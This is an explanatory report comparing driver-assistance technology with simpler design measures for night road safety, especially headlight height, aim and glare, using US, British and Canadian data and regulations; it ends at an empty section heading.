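# Night road safety: driver-assistance technology compared with simpler design measures

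## What makes driving at night dangerous, and what kinds of remedy are there?

Much of the work on night road safety concerns pedestrians, whom drivers often notice too late to stop. Engineers have tried simple design measures, such as lower or better-aimed headlamps, street lighting, speed limits and lower vehicle fronts. They have also tried cameras, radar and software that dim part of a headlight beam or brake when the driver does not. The two approaches compete for regulators' attention, and choosing between them requires a rough idea of how many people die, on which roads, and how much drivers can see there.

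The American figures are the fullest. Traffic crashes killed 7,080 pedestrians in the United States in 2024, according to *Pedestrians* (2026), a fact sheet from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Of those deaths, 76% happened in the dark, 20% in daylight and the rest at dawn or dusk. Deaths have fallen since a recent peak of 7,593 in 2022. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026) projects 6,732 deaths for 2025, 7% below the 2024 figure of 7,237. Both of these figures are based on state counts, which run about 2% above the federal ones.

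Darkness accounts for most of the long rise before that. The National Academies' *Improving Pedestrian Safety at Night* (2025) compares 2010 with 2020. Pedestrian deaths in the dark rose from 3,030 to 4,951, while deaths in daylight, dawn and dusk rose from 1,253 to 1,511, so nearly nine-tenths of the increase came after dark. In a 2017 travel survey, only 22% of walking trips began between 6 pm and 6 am, and only 20% of vehicle miles fell in those hours. Yet 75% of that year's pedestrian deaths happened in the dark, which implies that the risk per walk is roughly ten times higher at night. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the survey hours don't match the hours of darkness, which change with the seasons.

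"Dark" covers both a main road under street lamps and a country road with none. More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes in the US happen at night on unlit roads, according to *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. (AEB is automatic emergency braking.) Subtracting that share from the 76% of deaths that happen in the dark leaves roughly two-fifths on lit roads, so putting up lamps on unlit roads would leave much of the problem in place.

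Britain has far fewer pedestrian deaths than the United States, and less data on the lighting conditions in which they happen. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* (2025) counted 409 pedestrians killed in 2024, down from 671 in 2004. TRL (2026), a transport research company, reported in July that deaths among all British road users fell by 4% in 2025, to 1,538. The Department's pedestrian factsheet does not divide deaths by lighting, so it has no figure comparable to the American 76%. The closest figure comes from police officers, who marked 9% of the pedestrians in fatal or serious collisions as hard to see. Officers make that judgement quickly, and most of the casualties it covers survived. Serious collisions on weekdays peak between 3 pm and 6 pm, which is daylight for much of the year, so it would be rash to apply the American share to Britain. Night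 does appear to be more dangerous for people inside British cars. *Street lighting*, from the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA), reports that about a quarter of car travel takes place between 7 pm and 8 am, but that those hours account for a disproportionate share of the deaths and serious injuries.

Poor visibility explains only part of the extra risk at night. IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024 Pedestrians* (2026) estimates that 34% of pedestrians aged 16 and over who died between 9 pm and 6 am had a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more, compared with 20% of those who died at other times. Some pedestrians would still step in front of cars even if a remedy let every driver see perfectly.

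### Stopping distance and seeing distance

A car covers some ground before its brakes do anything, because the driver needs time to notice a hazard, recognise it and move a foot. It then needs more road in which to slow down. The total is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed in metres per second, t the driver's reaction time and a the deceleration under braking. Take t as 1.5 seconds and a as 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. At 40 mph (17.9 m/s) the car travels 26.8 m during the reaction and 22.8 m under braking, about 50 m in all. At 60 mph (26.8 m/s) the two parts are 40.2 m and 51.4 m, about 92 m in all. The speed has gone up by half and the stopping distance by more than four-fifths, since the braking part grows with the square of the speed.

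Whether 50 m or 92 m is short enough depends on the headlamps. The low beam (called dipped in Britain) is for use near other traffic. It points slightly downward and has a cut-off, an upper edge above which the lamp sends little light. The high beam, or main beam, has no cut-off and reaches much further. In *Headlights*, Brumbelow gives distances for one car, the 2024 Subaru Solterra. Its driver should see something in the left lane from about 62 m away on low beam and from about 162 m on high beam.

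So on low beam that driver can stop in time from 40 mph, with 12 m to spare, but not from 60 mph. At 60 mph the car covers 40 of the 62 m while the driver reacts, leaving about 21 m for braking, and it hits the obstacle at about 46 mph. Safety engineers say a driver is overdriving the headlights when the car needs more road to stop than the driver can see. For the Solterra, the formula puts this threshold at about 46 mph on low beam, which matches the impact speed only by coincidence, and about 86 mph on high beam.

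At 40 mph, the 12-metre margin is only two-thirds of a second, and a tired or surprised driver can easily take that much longer to react. If rain cut the deceleration to 4 m/s², the car would need 67 m to stop, and there would be no margin left.

Those 62 metres are also a generous figure for a person in dark clothes. An obstacle ought to become visible at that distance, but a driver who has glimpsed something still has to work out that it is a pedestrian. Dark clothing matters because of the difference between two measures of light. *Glare from vehicle lighting on UK roads* (Beard, Helman and Hammett, 2025), a review for the Department for Transport, defines both. Illuminance is the light that lands on a surface, in lux. Luminance is the light that comes off a source or surface in a given direction, per unit of its area, in candelas per square metre, and it is close to what people mean by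 brightness. A headlamp supplies the illuminance, but the driver's eye responds to luminance, and in particular to the contrast in luminance between a person and the background. At the same spot in the same beam, a black coat that reflects 5% of the light has a tenth of the luminance of a pale one that reflects 50%, and it may hardly stand out against an unlit road.

Illuminance from a lamp falls with the square of the distance. Even high beams at the British legal maximum of 430,000 candelas, as given by Beard and colleagues, put 43 lux on a surface 100 m away and only 11 lux at 200 m. The cut-off on low beams reduces the light further. If a pedestrian's dark coat shortened the Solterra driver's seeing distance by a third, the driver would begin to overdrive the headlights at about 35 mph instead of 46 mph.

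The pattern of American deaths fits this arithmetic. In the National Academies data for 2010 to 2020, 79% of the pedestrians killed by vehicles going straight ahead died in the dark. For vehicles turning left or right, which are usually slow, the share was under 30%. The share also rises with the speed limit, from 55% on roads limited to 30 mph or less to 79% at 35–50 mph and 81% above that. Faster roads also have more lanes, and few people walk along them by day, which would raise the share of deaths in the dark even if every driver could see perfectly. But the rise is what we would expect if drivers were going too fast to stop within the distance their headlights reach, and many of them seem to do so legally. Police recorded speeding in only 8.1% of the pedestrian deaths of 2024, according to Jackson and colleagues. Police miss some speeders, but they would have to miss a great many for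 speeding to explain most of these deaths.

High beams would solve much of this if drivers could leave them on without causing glare. Disability glare makes it harder to see because light from an oncoming lamp scatters inside the eye and reduces the contrast of everything else. Discomfort glare annoys or hurts. A light can cause either without the other. British law forbids drivers to dazzle other road users, and the Highway Code tells them to keep their headlights dipped when overtaking until they draw level with the other vehicle.

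Drivers often stay on low beam even when there is nobody to dazzle, though. Brumbelow cites a study around Ann Arbor, Michigan, in which only 18% of the drivers with enough empty road to use their high beams had them on.

### From fixed parts to automatic braking

The remedies differ in how much a device has to detect, and detect correctly, before they do any good.

Some remedies do not need to detect anything. A headlamp's mounting height (the height of its centre above the road) and its aim (the vertical angle at which it points) determine where the low beam's cut-off meets the road, and so how far ahead the driver can see and whether the beam strikes other people's eyes. The shape of the vehicle's front does not help the driver see or stop, but it affects how a pedestrian is injured in a crash. That matters in a country where light trucks (SUVs, pickups and vans) struck half of the pedestrians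 who died in 2024, among cases with a known vehicle type. Fixed parts cannot fail to detect a pedestrian as a sensor can, but they also cannot adapt, so a headlamp aimed perfectly in the showroom will point too high once the owner fills the boot with luggage.

Levelling devices fix that with a modest amount of sensing, measuring how the car is sitting and tilting the lamps back. Beard and colleagues explain that the UN rules Britain follows in effect require automatic levelling for light sources above 2,000 lumens, a unit of total light output. The requirement covers xenon bulbs, at about 3,000 lumens, but not ordinary halogen bulbs, at about 1,400.

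Most changes to the road are fixed measures. Street lighting adds light that does not depend on any car's lamps, so drivers can see farther. A lower speed limit shortens both the distance a car travels while the driver reacts and the distance it needs to brake. A driver needs 69 m to stop from 50 mph, compared with 92 m from 60 mph, and any collision at the lower speed is less severe. Sidewalks, refuge islands and barriers keep people and vehicles apart, so safety depends less on what anyone sees. In 2024, 62% of American pedestrian deaths occurred where there was no sidewalk. Some road measures do rely on detection. For example, IIHS lists beacons that alert drivers to a pedestrian at a crossing among the useful measures, and these need a push-button or a sensor to detect the pedestrian.

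Self-adjusting headlamps rely more heavily on sensing. Curve-adaptive lamps swivel with the steering wheel, which takes little sensing because the car always has a reading of the wheel's position. High-beam assist uses a camera to detect other vehicles' lights and switches between high and low beam, which addresses the Ann Arbor problem of drivers who never use the switch. The adaptive driving beam goes furthest, keeping the high beam on and dimming only the parts that would strike other road users, often by turning off individual LEDs in a cluster. If the camera misses an oncoming car, that car's driver gets the full beam.

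Automatic emergency braking (AEB) predicts a collision from camera or radar data and brakes without the driver; pedestrian AEB does this for people on foot. It is meant to shorten the reaction time, t in the formula. If a system needed half a second where a driver needs a second and a half, a car at 40 mph would stop in 32 m instead of 50. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) sets out the American rule, FMVSS 127, which requires these systems to respond to pedestrians at speeds from 10 to 73 km/h (about 6 to 45 mph) and includes track tests in darkness. The agency chose dark tests because more than three-quarters of pedestrian deaths happen outside daylight. These tests matter because IIHS had found that earlier systems cut pedestrian crashes by day and on lit roads but did almost nothing on unlit roads at night.

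Remedies therefore range from simple to automated, with many in between. A simple measure is not necessarily cheaper or easier to put in place than an automated one. NHTSA expected most carmakers to meet its braking rule mainly by upgrading software, whereas lighting a road requires columns, cables and decades of maintenance. Automated systems can also depend on simple measures. A camera needs light, and on an unlit road it relies on the same headlamps as the driver, so a badly aimed low beam can handicap both.

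Road safety officials use a principle called the Safe System to combine such measures, which the Department for Transport's *Road Safety Strategy* (2026) traces to Sweden in the 1980s. It assumes that people will make mistakes, so roads, speeds and vehicles should be designed to keep those mistakes from killing anyone. If one protection fails, another should catch the error. The British strategy accordingly promises a range of measures, including a consultation on requiring 18 vehicle safety technologies, research into which vehicle design features make headlamp glare worse, work with manufacturers on the growing size of vehicles, and new guidance on local speed limits.

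## How does headlight height change glare and seeing distance?

A low beam's mounting height and aim together decide where its cut-off falls, and simple geometry shows how much each contributes.

### Where the cut-off falls

Treat the cut-off as a straight line that leaves the lamp at height h and drops by s for every metre it travels. On a flat road its height at distance d is

y = h − s·d

and it meets the road at d = h/s. Take one lamp 0.66 m above the road, as on a low car, and another at 1.07 m, as on a large pickup. Point both down by 1%, which is 1 cm per metre or 0.57 degrees. The car's beam reaches the road at 66 m and the pickup's at 107 m.

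At the same aim, the pickup's driver gets 41 m more lit road, which is a lot given that a car needs about 92 m to stop from 60 mph. The distance h/s marks where direct light on the road surface ends, not how far the driver can see, so a dark coat 100 m away may still not stand out.

The pickup's lamp also lights more of a pedestrian. At 50 m, about the stopping distance from 40 mph, the top edge of the beam (the cut-off) is 16 cm above the road for the car and 57 cm for the pickup. The car therefore lights a pedestrian up to the ankles, and the pickup up to about the knees. On most low beams, the cut-off is higher on the kerb side to show pedestrians and signs, so these heights apply to the side facing oncoming traffic. A pedestrian crossing from that side gets the least light.

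The road looks darker under a lower lamp because the light strikes it at a shallower angle. A lamp of intensity I at height h gives an upright surface at distance d an illuminance of about I/d², regardless of h. It gives the road only about I·h/d³, so the car's lamp puts 62% as much light on the tarmac as the same lamp on the pickup. Pedestrians are upright, so the lower lamp mostly makes lane markings and potholes harder to see.

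Engineers can restore a low lamp's reach by aiming it less steeply downward. At a slope of 0.62%, the car's beam also meets the road at 107 m, but this leaves a smaller margin for error at long range.

### What a small tilt does

A driver coming the other way in a low car has eyes about 1.1 m above the road. If the car's and the pickup's lamps both point down by 1% (0.57 degrees), both cut-offs stay below those eyes, since even the pickup's starts at 1.07 m and falls from there. If both lamps are tilted up by one degree, they point 0.43 degrees upward, and the cut-offs climb by about 0.75 cm per metre. At 50 m, the car's cut-off is at 1.03 m, just under the oncoming driver's eyes, while the pickup's is at 1.44 m, which leaves that driver in the bright part of the beam.

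Aiming headlights one degree too high is enough to multiply the glare that reaches an oncoming driver by eight, according to *The Foggy State of Regulating Headlight Brightness*, an article in the law and policy publication The Regulatory Review. A car with 2.7 m between its axles tilts that far when its tail sinks 4.7 cm relative to its nose, which can happen with a full boot and back seat.

The geometry also gives the upward error that a lamp can absorb before its cut-off touches an eye at height e. As a slope, it is s + (e − h)/d. For an eye at 1.1 m, the allowances in degrees are:

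| Distance | Car lamp, 0.66 m, 1% down | Pickup lamp, 1.07 m, 1% down | Car lamp, 0.66 m, 0.62% down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 1.6° | 0.6° | 1.4° |
| 50 m | 1.1° | 0.6° | 0.9° |
| 100 m | 0.8° | 0.6° | 0.6° |
| 200 m | 0.7° | 0.6° | 0.5° |

The car's lamp has far more room for error than the pickup's up close, but this advantage shrinks with distance. With its aim flattened to match the pickup's reach, the car's lamp still does better out to 107 m but slightly worse beyond that.

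Raising a lamp by 41 cm adds as much glare for another driver as tilting it up by 0.9 degrees when that driver is 25 m away, 0.5 degrees at 50 m and 0.2 degrees at 100 m. Height matters most in close traffic, where the light is also strongest.

Headlight height matters most when a tall vehicle closely follows a low one, even if its lamps are aimed correctly. When the lamps are 10 m behind a car's mirrors, a 1% downward slope lowers the cut-off by only 10 cm at the mirrors. The car lamp's cut-off is then at 0.56 m, and its beam lands on the boot of the car in front. The pickup lamp's is at 0.97 m, roughly level with a low car's door mirrors. A lamp at 1.37 m, the American maximum, would have its cut-off at 1.27 m and fill the door mirrors with light. Re-aiming can hardly fix this, because lowering that cut-off to 0.95 m at 10 m would take a slope of 4.2%, and the beam would then reach the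 road only 33 m ahead. The glare from a following truck can also last for miles, while an oncoming truck passes in seconds.

### Height in the American and UN rules

FMVSS 108, the American vehicle lighting standard, allows headlamps to be mounted 22 to 54 inches (559 to 1,372 mm) above the road. eCFR's *Standard No. 108; Lamps, reflective devices, and associated equipment* requires manufacturers to measure this height from the centre of the lamp with the vehicle at curb weight, meaning fuelled but carrying no people or cargo.

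Under the standard, technicians test the headlamp apart from the vehicle, fixing it to a stand in a laboratory and measuring its intensity, in candelas, at set angles. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Lamps, Reflective Devices, and Associated Equipment* (2022) explains that the standard requires a minimum of light in areas on and around the road and limits the light in directions where oncoming and preceding vehicles would be.

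Laboratory tests measure a headlight's glare at fixed angles, but the angle from the lamp to another driver's eyes depends on how high the lamp is mounted. From a lamp at 0.66 m, a line half a degree above the horizontal is 1.10 m high after 50 m, level with the eyes of a driver in a low car. From a lamp at 1.37 m, the same line is 1.81 m high, above the roof of most cars. From that higher lamp, the low car driver's eyes are 0.3 degrees below the horizontal, where a low beam is supposed to light the road. Two vehicles can therefore carry identical lamps that pass the laboratory test, and only the one with the higher lamps will dazzle the driver of a low car.

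American aim makes this worse because it leaves little downward slope. Lighting researcher John Bullough's workshop slides, *Has Headlight Glare Worsened in the New Millenium?* (2025), give the vertical aim of headlamps on tested vehicles. In 2016 it ranged from 0.65 degrees down to 0.25 degrees up. By 2022 the range had narrowed to between 0.31 degrees down and 0.23 degrees up, and a quarter of the lamps pointed exactly level. Bullough rightly counts this as an improvement in accuracy. But when a lamp is level, s is zero and the formula reduces to y = h, so the cut-off stays at lamp height at every distance, and any lamp mounted above an oncoming driver's eyes shines into them.

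The UN rules, which Britain and the EU follow, tie aim to height. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 48* (2024), from the UN's economic commission for Europe, covers how lamps sit on the vehicle and leaves the testing of the lamp itself to separate regulations. The 2016 text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, allows dipped headlamps from 500 to 1,200 mm above the ground. It then sets the slope of the cut-off according to the height of the lamp's lower edge:

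| Lower edge of lamp | Downward slope when first set | Downward slope allowed under load |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 m | 1.0–1.5% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 0.8–1.0 m | 1.0–1.5% or 1.5–2.0%, as the manufacturer chooses | 0.5–2.5% or 1.0–3.0%, to match |
| Above 1.0 m | 1.5–2.0% | 1.0–3.0% |

The manufacturer sets the initial slope with only a driver in the car. The slope must stay within the wider range, and the beam must point downward, under a series of static loads such as a full set of passengers or a heavily loaded boot. The same lamp has a slightly lower height under the UN rule than under the American standard, FMVSS 108, because the UN rule measures to the lamp's lower edge and FMVSS 108 to its centre.

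If the pickup's lamp has its lower edge at 1.07 m, the rule requires a downward slope of at least 1.5%, which cuts its reach from 107 m to 71 m, barely more than the car lamp's 66 m. After a one-degree upward tilt, the pickup's cut-off is 1.19 m high at 50 m, about 9 cm above the oncoming driver's eyes instead of 34 cm. The rule therefore removes nearly all of a tall lamp's extra reach and most of its extra glare. It does little to reduce glare in mirrors, because the extra half a per cent of slope lowers the cut-off by only 5 cm at 10 m.

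The bands also create a sudden drop in reach at a mounting height of 1 m. A lamp with its lower edge at 0.99 m may start at a downward slope of 1% and reach 99 m, while one at 1.01 m must start at 1.5% and reaches 67 m. A manufacturer that wants reach therefore has a reason to mount lamps just below 1 m. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R48* (2023), a record of the proposal for a newer version of the regulation, the 09 series of amendments, lists new requirements on beam slope in relation to mounting height and notes that the UN's vehicle forum backed them in March 2024. Driving Vision News, a trade newsletter, reports that the amendments came into force in September 2024 and will apply to new types of car from September 2027, along with a requirement for automatic levelling.

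### A track test of nine vehicles

We can use geometry to predict where the light goes, but not how much it bothers people or how much it slows them. *Blinded by the Light* (Lau, Burns and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Transport Canada, the federal transport department, tried to measure both effects. They parked nine vehicles with their low beams on along the oncoming lane of a 6.9 km test track in Quebec. After dark, 23 people each drove the same sedan past them at 50 km/h for three laps.

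About seven seconds after each vehicle, the driver rated the glare from 1 (unnoticeable) to 9 (unbearable). Meanwhile, a small red light on a stalk attached to the driver's head came on every three to five seconds, and the driver pressed a finger switch on seeing it. The team compared each driver's response times near a vehicle with that driver's response time on first approaching it.

The vehicles came from the department's existing fleet, three with each kind of lamp: halogen, HID (high-intensity discharge, or xenon) and LED. In order of height they were:

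| Vehicle | Lamp | Mounting height | Illuminance at a driver's eye height |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR-V | Halogen | 740 mm | 1.4 lux |
| Outback | HID | 770 mm | 3.9 lux |
| GLC | LED | 780 mm | 4.6 lux |
| Acadia | Halogen | 808 mm | 3.8 lux |
| XT4 | HID | 810 mm | 14.5 lux |
| Q8 | LED | 815 mm | 2.2 lux |
| Edge | HID | 880 mm | 2.9 lux |
| Highlander | Halogen | 885 mm | 9.3 lux |
| Silverado | LED | 1,075 mm | 47.1 lux |

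In a study by Lau and colleagues, drivers gave the Silverado, a pickup, an average glare rating of 7.9 and the XT4, a small SUV, 6.7. Both ratings were significantly worse than those of the other seven vehicles and above 6, the level at which the researchers consider glare a problem. Vehicles with headlights mounted at 880 mm or higher had the worst ratings of any height group, and vehicles with HID or LED lamps were rated worse than those with halogen. The researchers conclude that glare depends mainly on the light reaching the eye and on mounting height, and less on lamp technology.

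The evidence on illuminance is much stronger than the evidence on height. The study had only one vehicle for each combination of lamp type and height, so it cannot distinguish the effect of high-mounted LEDs from the effect of this particular Silverado. That truck was the highest of the nine vehicles and also the brightest, with more than three times the illuminance of the next. Without it, the two remaining vehicles in the high group average 6.1 lux, slightly less than the medium group's 6.8. The statistical tests look very decisive, but they show only that 23 people agreed about these nine vehicles, so the study needed more vehicles rather than more drivers.

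Other comparisons in the table suggest that brightness explains the discomfort. The Acadia, XT4 and Q8 have lamps within 7 mm of one another in height, yet drivers found only the XT4's glare a problem. It delivered 14.5 lux, compared with 3.8 and 2.2 for the other two. The Edge's lamps are 7 cm higher than the XT4's but bothered people less. Lau and colleagues also cite IIHS work in which vehicles delivering more than 10 lux at distances of 5 to 10 m were more likely to cause discomfort. Of the nine vehicles in the table, only the Silverado and the XT4 exceed 10 lux.

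Height may still explain some of the Silverado's 47 lux, since a lamp at 1,075 mm sits almost level with a low car's driver. Aim may also have contributed, because the team checked the vehicles for obvious misalignment but did not measure or vary their aim. An eightfold increase from one degree of upward error would raise an ordinary 6 lux to about 47. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to mount the same lamp at several heights and test it at several known angles at each.

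Mounting height made no significant difference to drivers' response times. Drivers responded 0.20 seconds more slowly on average near halogen lamps, 0.26 near HID and 0.29 near LED, and the differences between halogen and each of the others were statistically significant. In the 0.09 seconds between halogen and LED, a car travels 1.3 m at 50 km/h and 2.4 m at 60 mph, which would lengthen stopping distance slightly if the difference carries over to real hazards.

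It is doubtful that this carries over. The longest delay, 0.30 seconds, came near the Outback, which has low lamps and delivered under 4 lux. Drivers also missed fewer red lights near LED lamps than near HID ones, the opposite of what we would expect if LED glare was blinding them. The red-light test comes from research on distraction, and a lit signal fixed to the driver's own head is much easier to see than a person in a dark coat beyond a pair of headlamps. Half the drivers were also younger than 28, and the eye scatters more light with age. The study is decent evidence that brighter light at the eye causes discomfort, but weak evidence on how mounting height affects what drivers can see.

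### Should regulators cap headlight height?

Between 1996 and 2023, headlamp height on American vehicles rose 21% and drivers' eye height rose 9%, according to Bullough's slides. For *A Survey of Vehicle Forward Lighting System Mounting Height*, a paper for the engineering society SAE, Bullough (2025) measured both heights on the most popular vehicles sold in the United States because older estimates predate the shift to SUVs and pickups.

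The percentages make the change look larger than it is for the average driver, because eyes start out higher than lamps. If the typical lamp was at 0.66 m in 1996 and the typical eye at 1.1 m, the lamp has risen by 14 cm and the eye by 10 cm, so the gap between them has closed by only 4 cm. People who still drive low cars are worse off, because their eyes are at the same height as before while the typical lamp facing them is 14 cm higher. Pickup lamps are well above the average height.

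Bullough asks whether all vehicles, including pickups and SUVs, should have a maximum headlight mounting height, but he names no figure. He argues that lower lamps would reduce both disability glare and discomfort glare and shorten the time eyes take to recover after a bright light has passed. Limiting how blue LED light may be, or setting a minimum lamp size, would help only with discomfort. A height limit is also easy to enforce, since an inspector needs only a tape measure, and its effect lasts for the life of the vehicle. By contrast, headlight aim drifts, and The Regulatory Review counts only ten states that check it at inspections.

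The right height cap depends heavily on how much misaim it should tolerate. If the cut-off slopes down at 1%, keeping it below a 1.1 m eye height at 50 m after a one-degree upward tilt requires a lamp no higher than 0.73 m. All nine of the Canadian test vehicles would fail, even the small HR-V. For a half-degree tilt the limit is 1.16 m, and all nine would pass. Copying the UN's 1,200 mm cap would therefore lower the top of the American range but require no change to a truck like the Silverado.

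A cap on headlight height strict enough to matter would reduce seeing distance somewhat for drivers of tall vehicles. Lowering a lamp from 1.07 m to 0.80 m, with the downward aim still at 1%, shortens its reach from 107 m to 80 m. Flattening the aim to 0.75% restores the reach but causes more glare at long range whenever the lamp tilts up. How much this should count against a cap depends on the reach drivers have now. European pickups already lack the extra reach because of the UN aim rule, and low cars never had it. American pickup drivers would lose reach they now have, and pedestrians in front of them would be somewhat less well lit.

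Manufacturers would also object that a high bonnet with headlamps at its top corners is part of how pickups look, and that trucks working off the road need lamps clear of mud and rocks. The UN rule lets heavy off-road trucks mount dipped headlamps as high as 1,500 mm for that second reason, provided the beams are initially aimed downward at a steeper slope of 2.0–2.5%. Neither objection holds for an ordinary family SUV. Several models already have their low beams in the bumper, with only a thin strip of daytime running lights at bonnet level.

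The most serious objection is that aim matters more than height. Bullough himself notes that researchers have frequently named aim as the biggest factor in glare, and that headlight aim in the United States has been consistently poor. Beyond about 25 m, a one-degree aiming error moves the cut-off by more than the 41 cm difference in height between the car's lamp and the pickup's.

*Re-Aiming* (Lerch and Hamm, 2025), a white paper from the Technical University of Darmstadt, cites several studies in which people noticed no significant glare from properly adjusted headlamps, and a Darmstadt study in which 75% of the vehicles examined had badly adjusted headlamps. Factories can set a lamp's aim to within about a tenth of a degree, but vibration and worn mountings shift it over the years, and load, tyre pressure and temperature change it from day to day. A significant share of lamps are still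 misaligned even after a workshop has readjusted them.

Lerch and Hamm are proposing a system that re-aims headlamps automatically, so they have a reason to blame glare on poor aim. Their 75% figure also includes lamps that point too low or sideways, many of which do not dazzle anyone. Germany applies the UN rule, which requires higher-mounted lamps to point further down, so a finding that correct aim removes most glare there does not apply to the United States, where a correctly aimed lamp can point level from 1.3 m off the ground.

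Regulators could also set limits on light that assume some lamps will be misaimed, and Bullough sketches a way to do this. A typical halogen lamp in 2019 sent 5,000 candelas straight ahead. When a lamp tilts up by half a degree, the light that was half a degree below the horizontal goes straight ahead. That happens 44 times for every 100 times a lamp is level, so Bullough would allow about 11,000 candelas at that angle, reasoning that rarer glare can be stronger. Upward tilts of a full degree happen 9 times per 100, and the same calculation gives a limit of 54,000 candelas one degree below the horizontal. He suggests an overall ceiling of perhaps 30,000. The scheme would make misaimed bright lamps safer, but like FMVSS 108 it sets limits by angle from the lamp, so it doesn't account for the lamp's height.

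For oncoming traffic, the United States could get most of the benefit of a cap on headlight height, without truck redesigns, by adopting the UN requirement that higher headlights point further down. This would do little for a driver with a tall truck close behind. To clear mirrors 10 m ahead, a headlight at the American maximum height of 1.37 m would have to point down so steeply that its beam would reach only 33 m. Lower or dimmer headlights would help that driver.

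## How much harm does headlight glare do, compared with too little light?

Lowering or dimming a headlamp reduces glare for other drivers but gives the vehicle's own driver less light. Whether that is worthwhile depends largely on how many crashes are caused by glare and how many by too little light. IIHS has published estimates of both, and they strongly suggest that too little light is the bigger problem.

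### Glare in American crash reports

Police in some American states can mark glare as a factor on crash reports. In *Headlight glare in police-reported crash data*, Brumbelow (2025) collected about a decade of reports from 11 such states, covering 23.8 million crashes. Only two of the states have separate codes for sun glare and headlight glare, so Brumbelow used the date, time and place of each crash to calculate the sun's position. If the sun was more than six degrees below the horizon, the glare must have come from a lamp.

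| Position of the sun | Crashes with glare recorded | Share of all glare crashes |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20° above the horizon | 0.4% | 38% |
| 0–20° above | 2.3% | 55% |
| 0–6° below (twilight) | 0.2% | 1% |
| More than 6° below (night) | 0.1% | 6% |

Police recorded glare in roughly 9,000 of the 6.4 million night crashes, or one or two per thousand. The rate changed little while headlights were changing fast. Compared with 2017, it was 11% higher in 2015, 9% lower in 2020 and 5% higher in 2023. The share of new headlight systems that earned IIHS's top rating, "good", rose from 7% in 2017 to 51% in 2025, and by 2023 more than 40% of the vehicles in crashes were 2017 models or newer.

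In Florida, Illinois and New York, Brumbelow then paired each driver whose night crash report mentioned glare with a driver who had crashed in the same county in similar conditions without it. The glare drivers were 5.6 to 7.6 years older on average. People aged 70 were about twice as common among them as among the other drivers, and people aged 80 about four times as common, but people aged 55 to 60 were no more common. Cataracts probably explain part of this, because a clouded lens scatters more light. More than half of Americans over 65 develop cataracts, according to *Impact of Oncoming Headlight Glare With Cataracts* (Hwang, Tuccar-Burak and colleagues, 2018), and people with mild cataracts often still see well enough to hold an unrestricted licence.

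Pairing drivers by age and sex instead showed that glare crashes were more common on two-lane local roads with low speed limits in Florida and on undivided roads in Illinois, where nothing separates drivers from oncoming headlamps. In New York, 38% of drivers in glare crashes were driving in rain, compared with 11% of the others. Drivers in glare crashes in Florida and New York also tended to have older cars. Brumbelow suggests that weaker headlamps on these cars may have left their drivers more exposed to glare from other vehicles.

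Brumbelow searched the officers' written accounts in Ohio's database for words such as "blinded" and "high beam", read every match and found 220 night crashes between 2017 and 2024 in which headlight glare played a part. Oncoming vehicles caused the glare in 88% of them and following vehicles in 8%. More than half of the drivers left their lane, 45% to the right and 12% to the left. Another 23% failed to see something in the lane ahead, and 15% misjudged a turn. Most crashes involved a single vehicle hitting an object (53%) or a parked vehicle (18%). Passingham's *Full beam ahead?*, written for the consumer group Which?, reports a similar British case. An inquest heard in August 2026 that the broadcaster Dame Jenni Murray had crashed into stationary vehicles in London after oncoming headlights dazzled her.

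Brumbelow found no support in the cited sources for the claim that glare from oncoming high beams accounts for 12% to 15% of all traffic accidents in the United States, a far higher figure than one or two per thousand. The claim appears in *Study on the Influence of Opposing Glare from Vehicle High-Beam Headlights* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2022), which cites a 1993 article by Michael Janoff on the design of road lighting. Brumbelow found neither the figure nor any analysis of crash data in that article. The 2022 study's own research was a laboratory test in which 24 drivers judged a headlamp in a blacked-out room 12 metres long. LightAware, a British charity, repeated the figure in 2023, and Brumbelow thinks this may have led to a similar claim in a parliamentary debate in 2024.

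The number is also implausible. Night crashes made up 27% of the total in Brumbelow's 11 states, so if glare caused 12% to 15% of all crashes, it would cause about half of those at night.

### What better headlights prevent

IIHS drives new cars around a track and measures how far ahead their beams deliver 5 lux at the edges of the road, 25 cm above the ground. Among headlights that pass the glare test, this distance ranges from 38 m to 141 m for low beams along the right edge of a straight road. A headlight system gets demerits if it falls short of the target distances or shines too much light into an oncoming driver's eyes. IIHS rates a system good if it has 10 or fewer demerits and poor if it has more than 30.

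Brumbelow (2021), in *Lighting the way*, compared these results with 43,659 single-vehicle crashes at night in 11 states. He removed the demerits for glare, since a car's glare does not affect its own driver. Cars had 7% fewer daytime crashes per mile for every 10 fewer demerits. Headlamps make little difference by day, so this gap must come mostly from the drivers or from other features of the cars. After he allowed for it, 10 fewer demerits still went with 4.6% fewer single-vehicle crashes at night (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 7.0%).

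The results by rating, compared with poor headlights, were:

| Visibility rating | All single-vehicle night crashes | Night pedestrian crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 10% fewer (16% fewer to 2% fewer) | 7% fewer (26% fewer to 17% more) |
| Acceptable | 15% fewer (22% fewer to 6% fewer) | 12% fewer (31% fewer to 13% more) |
| Good | 19% fewer (38% fewer to 6% more) | 23% fewer (59% fewer to 45% more) |

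IIHS usually quotes the bottom row, 19% for single-vehicle crashes and 23% for pedestrian crashes. Neither figure is statistically significant, because good headlights were still rare and only 1.6% of the single-vehicle crashes involved a car that had them. If the same share held for the 1,796 night pedestrian crashes, the 23% would rest on about 30 collisions. The evidence that more light prevents single-vehicle crashes is much stronger, since the marginal and acceptable results are both significant and the benefit grows with each step up in rating. The pedestrian estimates all show a benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

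The biggest gains came from lighting bends better. Lighting curves about 10 m further ahead was associated with roughly 10% fewer night crashes, while lighting an extra 20 m along the right edge of a straight road on low beam was associated with 5% fewer. Wider beams light bends better, and a beam can be widened without raising its cut-off, so some of the benefit is possible without more glare for other drivers.

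### Is poor light a hundred times worse?

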